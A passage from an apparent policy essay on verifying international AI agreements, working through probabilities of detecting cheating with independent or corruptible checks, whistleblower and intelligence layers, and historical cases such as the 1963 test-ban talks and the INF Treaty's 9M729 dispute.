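| Two passes from independent channels, each with q = 0.3 | 93.1% | 13.7% | 87% |
| Two passes, with a 0.3 chance that one corrupt supplier controls both channels | 93.2% | 30.7% | 75% |

A perfect device would add only 5 percentage points, because a corrupt channel would still pass every cheat. Cutting q to 0.05 would add 15 points with the same device. Engineers trying to convince a rival may therefore gain more from joint design and protection against tampering than from a more accurate sensor.

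Two governments can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same pass. If Washington put q at 0.02 for an American-made enclave and Beijing put it at 0.3, Washington would be 89 per cent confident of compliance and Beijing 72 per cent. Their conclusions also depend on their starting beliefs. With q = 0.3, a government that initially thought its rival only 20 per cent likely to comply would be just 39 per cent confident after the pass.

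A fail is stronger evidence than a pass here. A corrupt channel never reports a fail, so a fail is 18 times as likely from a cheating prover as from an honest one, whatever the value of q. If the prover was equally likely to be cheating or honest before the check, a fail raises the probability of cheating to about 95 per cent.

A second channel helps only to the extent that it can fail independently of the first. If the two channels are independent, a compliant party passes both with probability 0.965², or about 0.931, and a cheat does so with probability 0.37², or about 0.137. Two passes then raise the belief that the party is compliant to 87 per cent. If one supplier could corrupt both channels, a cheat would pass both with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10², or 0.307, and the belief would reach only 75 per cent.

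### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. If fully developed, each layer could check compliance without the others. The working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | What could defeat it |
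|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Signed records of what the chips ran | A dishonest supplier or a flaw in the chip |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Corrupt taps, or encryption the verifier cannot read |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signs, compared with the declared work | False readings, or violations smaller than the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports from staff | A small, loyal team |
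| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | People who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Counter-intelligence |

Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, though how much assurance is unclear. They expect that a determined state could evade the three technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

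If all six layers were independent channels like those in the example, with q = 0.3, six passes would raise a 50 per cent belief to more than 99 per cent. If a single actor had a 0.3 chance of controlling all six, six passes would raise the belief to only 73 per cent. This is slightly below the 75 per cent for two passes because six honest devices would often produce at least one false alarm, which makes a perfect record a little suspicious.

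The technical layers share several weaknesses. Taps and sensors may send their data to the same jointly secured computers for analysis, so corrupting those computers could defeat both layers. If those computers used the same AI chips as the prover, a backdoor in the chip could defeat the on-chip layer too. Baker and colleagues suggest also running the declared work on hardware from a supplier the verifier trusts.

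In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten detection methods and a way to evade each. They argue that the strengths of some methods can make up for the weaknesses of others, but one action can evade several methods at once. For example, a state that makes its own chips avoids both customs records and any reporting features a foreign manufacturer might have added.

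Whistleblowers and interviews could both fail if a state confined its secret to a few carefully chosen people. But a technical check and a human one are less likely to fail together, because a state that wants to corrupt a chip or a sensor needs engineers to design the change and staff to install it, and any of them might talk. Adding a whistleblower programme to a set of sensors may therefore improve verification more than adding another set of sensors.

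Whether the checks are independent matters most when the evidence conflicts. Suppose the odds of a violation start out even, then five technical checks report a pass and a whistleblower channel reports a violation, each with the error rates given earlier and q = 0.3. If all six are independent, the chance of a violation is about 13 per cent. If one actor could have corrupted all five technical checks together, the chance is about 87 per cent.

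### Whistleblowers and spies

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, according to Baker and colleagues. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94 per cent. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be about 18 per cent, and careful vetting would reduce it further. Automation could also make a report less likely, because a company that uses AI to do its research needs fewer people.

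A state may monitor its employees' phones and computers, so a confidential telephone line is not enough. Baker and colleagues propose regular visits to a nearby office that the verifier secures. Every selected employee would stay for the same length of time so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Employees could also read the parts of their employer's declaration about their own work, on a computer that both sides supervised. An engineer who knew nothing of a secret programme might still notice that the declaration gave the wrong purpose for a training run.

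Rewards can encourage people to report violations. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. People may also invent violations to collect a reward, so a programme should pay only after a report has been independently confirmed. Even a large reward may not persuade someone whose government could charge them with treason.

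National intelligence is the layer that depends least on the prover's cooperation. Nuclear inspectors already rely on it to find secret sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the IAEA receives voluntary tips from national agencies, combines them with its own limited information and then investigates. A country with weak intelligence services might also be somewhat reassured that the United States and China watch each other closely.

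Arms control treaties refer to satellites and similar tools as "national technical means". SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has criticised negotiators for leaving this term undefined because it expected misunderstanding and friction to result. The problem would be harder in an AI agreement, because governments are used to being photographed from space, but few would agree to let a rival hack into their data centres, even to check compliance.

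Baker finds that the strongest widely used systems for verifying nuclear non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans have had no known major failures. That is encouraging, but these systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and nobody can count undetected violations. Weaker, earlier systems missed major violations.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

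The negotiating positions had already changed a great deal. According to TIME's chronology of the talks, the Americans suggested 20 inspections and Moscow responded in August 1960 by offering three. In November 1961 it withdrew that offer and accused the West of wanting to send "NATO spies". The two sides also misunderstood each other. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four inspections would be enough, while Dean recalled suggesting eight to ten.

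Neither three nor seven inspections a year could have removed the doubt. Suppose 100 unexplained shocks occurred in a year and five were secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 14 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections, and 31 per cent with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious shocks, but no obvious technical threshold lies between the two numbers. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

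American officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that the US government thought the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons, but that advances in seismology had made the American demand for inspections look unwarranted. Western governments also feared that weak controls would set a bad precedent for later agreements, according to ADST (2016), an American organisation that records diplomats' recollections.

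In April the United States and Britain reportedly proposed 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. This offer did not break the deadlock either. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, and reached agreement in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Both sides went on testing underground for decades.

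Negotiators on AI could make a similar trade by covering only very large training runs, which are hard to hide. They would then have to accept that smaller runs could continue, including some that might produce dangerous models.

### Detection in time to respond

In the 1980s, the American negotiator Paul Nitze offered a practical standard for how much verification is enough. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes his definition of "effective verification", which requires a government to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. A system can meet this standard even if it misses small violations.

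The speed of detection matters as much as the eventual chance of detection. Suppose a secret training run takes 13 weeks and a rival needs nine weeks to respond, perhaps by strengthening its cyber defences. To be ready when the run ends, the rival must detect it and decide to act within the first four weeks. If monitoring has an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing the run each week, it has a 95 per cent chance of doing so before the run ends (1 − 0.8^13), but only a 59 per cent chance in the first four weeks (1 − 0.8^4).

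A government that can respond in time can also accept more doubt. Suppose it values an agreement that both sides keep at 3, an open race at 1, and holding back while its rival cheats at −5. If p is its belief that the rival will comply, it should prefer the agreement when

3p − 5(1 − p) > 1,

or when p is above 75 per cent. The 72 per cent from a single pass would not be enough. If early detection and a prepared response reduced the harm from cheating to −2, the threshold would fall to 60 per cent and the same pass would be enough. Better defences can therefore make an agreement acceptable without any improvement in verification.

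What counts as a significant violation will also change as developers get more from the same computing power. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can prevent violations of a fixed computing limit indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced systems while countries prepare defences against abilities that will eventually spread.

### When a finding is ambiguous

A verifier that checks 100 honest data centres every month, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, will raise about 60 false alarms a year. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, shutting down a centre with 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million. Doing this after every false alarm would cost about $2 billion a year and might destroy support for the agreement. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on a series of steps that begins with cheap ones. Baker and colleagues outline several increasingly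 severe options, which could form the following procedure:

1. *Clarification.* The verifier describes the anomaly and the prover explains it, preserving all relevant records in the meantime. A permanent commission of technical experts from both sides could handle the exchange. A power reading might have an innocent cause, such as a faulty cooling system.
2. *Focused inspection.* If the explanation is inadequate, the verifier checks more records, chips or staff at the suspected site. It might next ask for more detailed test outputs and, as a last resort, let people examine some of the code.
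3. *Temporary pause.* If the suspected activity could cause serious harm before the investigation ends, the prover shuts down the relevant chips for a fixed period. The agreement could compensate a prover that turns out to be innocent.
4. *Proportionate response.* If the doubt remains or the evidence shows a violation, the other parties choose a response that fits its seriousness and the strength of the evidence. They might suspend some benefits of the agreement, stop complying with a matching obligation or impose sanctions.

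Suppose a relying party is 95 per cent confident that a prover is complying when an alarm sounds. With the error rates used earlier, the alarm raises the chance of a violation from 5 to about 49 per cent. If an independent focused inspection with the same error rates also returned a fail, the chance would rise to about 95 per cent. A pass would lower it to 9 per cent if nobody could have corrupted the inspection, but only to 27 per cent if q were 0.3. The focused inspection should therefore use different equipment and people from those that raised the alarm.

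On-site visits have limits even when the host cooperates. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes an inspection as a snapshot of one place at one time. If inspectors find idle chips on Tuesday, they cannot tell from the visit what the chips did on Monday. The prover therefore has to preserve its records at the first step.

Each step also needs a deadline, because a party that is cheating can finish its work while questions go back and forth. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* rejects the assumption that complaints to the American–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission would receive a satisfactory response. The foundation was sceptical of arms control agreements between the two countries, but a commission that works by consent cannot force a party to give a useful answer.

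A pause can stop chips at known sites, but a hidden data centre would keep running. If the evidence suggests that one exists, the other parties may need to strengthen their defences while they investigate.

A proportionate response depends on how serious the violation is. Local officials may break a rule because they misunderstand it, while other violations defeat the agreement's purpose and may amount to a *material breach* under the law of treaties. A late declaration of one training run would probably be the first kind of violation, and a secret training programme the second. A paper published by Deep Cuts, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes.

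If every penalty required near-certainty, a cheat could commit several small violations, each too doubtful to punish. Baker and colleagues suggest that partial penalties could deter this. Such penalties will sometimes fall on an innocent party, so they should be easy to reverse.

### Provider, customer or state

Even clear evidence of a forbidden training run may not show who was responsible. Suppose a company in one country rents chips from a cloud provider in another. The company may have lied about what it used them for, the provider may have helped to hide the run, or either government may have ordered it. Sanctions on the wrong party would punish someone who could not have prevented the violation.

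*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using reporting duties to assign responsibility. A cloud provider should normally notice a violation on its own machines before an international verifier does, and a government should notice one on its territory. If the provider reports the customer, suspicion falls mainly on the customer, but if it stays silent, that counts as evidence of its complicity.

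That inference is sound only if the provider could have known. A customer might rent 20,000 chips from each of five providers in different countries and combine them for one large run. Each provider would see a job below the reporting threshold. To detect the run, the providers would have to report large rentals to a shared register that identified the customer behind each one. Encryption might also prevent a provider from seeing what a job does, although the provider could still report how many chips it used and for how long.

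Either the US or the Chinese government could plausibly claim that it had not known about a company's violation. Lee and Hedlin wrote in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* in October 2026 that no US federal law specifically required AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's government has broad authority over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. If an agreement required both governments to collect such reports, it would be less believable for either to claim ignorance.

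A government should remain responsible even when it did not know about a violation. A treaty could require each state to prevent violations on its territory and to stop any it learns about. Other parties would then not have to prove that the state had ordered a company's secret run. They could ask whether the state investigated promptly, shut the run down and shared the evidence.

### The 9M729 missile

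The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It led to two very different disputes. In 1990 the United States learned that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had SS-23 missiles, which the treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. None of the three countries was a party to the treaty, and the Soviet Union had itself insisted on provisions for missiles that the United States had supplied to its allies, according to The Foreign Service Journal. The dispute was about what the treaty allowed, not whether the missiles existed.

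The later dispute, over a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729, was about the facts. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States relied on intelligence. It publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. In November 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to shorter distances. The treaty allowed the first kind of test for some missiles not intended for ground launch, but Coats said the two kinds together had let Russia develop a banned missile.

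Russia denied this and complained that the United States had not supplied proof. In January 2019 it showed the missile's container and launcher to journalists and foreign military officers, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States declined to attend, arguing that a parked launcher could not show how far its missile could fly. Russia in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania, which Russia said could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied this. Ryan (2017) had warned in *After the INF Treaty* that the United States was itself close to violating the treaty, if it had not already done so.

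Outsiders could not check the American claim because releasing the flight data might have revealed how the United States collected it. An outsider who suspected Washington of wanting to leave the treaty would allow for the chance that it would have made the accusation whether or not there was a violation. If that chance were 0.3 and the other error rates stayed the same, the accusation would raise the outsider's belief in a violation from 50 to only 74 per cent.

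In December 2018, NATO's foreign ministers backed the American finding that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. Their support was further evidence only to the extent that they had sources of their own, since an ally that only reads an American file and agrees with it has not checked the finding independently. The Dutch government said its own intelligence confirmed the violation, which was stronger support, though outsiders could not examine that intelligence either. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 without having persuaded Russia to admit a violation.

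An accusation about a secret data centre could lead to the same deadlock. A government might know of the site from an employee it could not name or from a computer it had hacked. It could use this evidence only to choose a place to inspect, so that others would not have to accept it. Inspectors could then report what they found without revealing the source of the tip, as the IAEA does with suspected nuclear sites. But the inspectors would need access, and a host could move the chips or refuse entry while it argued that the tip was a pretext.

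### An interest in restraint

Daley accepts in War on the Rocks that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. He imagines a duty to declare large training runs in advance, which could appeal to both sides if neither expected a lead to last. A government that thought a large enough lead would give it a permanent advantage would have little reason to warn its rival.

With the values used earlier, a leading state that valued an open race at 4 and an agreement that both sides kept at 3 would reject the agreement even if it were certain that its rival would comply. Improving q, using better sensors or adding layers could not change that. Verification makes a difference for a government that would prefer mutual restraint to a race but fears that its rival will cheat.

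These two kinds of government are hard to tell apart because both may say that verification is inadequate. According to the foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, arguments about it often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. If a government makes new technical demands each time its rival meets the old ones, it probably objects to the agreement itself.

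The test-ban talks suggest that a shared interest can be too weak to support some kinds of verification. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the end of the crisis had made it possible to solve the simpler question of nuclear tests. In his next letter he accepted Kennedy's wishes on the location of two automatic seismic stations. But the two leaders could not agree on inspections and settled for a treaty that did not need them.

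Interests can also change suddenly, while verification takes time to build. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that governments greatly strengthened inspections because Iraq had nearly built a bomb. He recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI, with legal powers that governments could quickly expand if they became willing. After a serious AI accident, two governments might be ready to accept limits within weeks. They could start interviewing staff almost at once, but they could not design, vet and install trustworthy sensors in that time.
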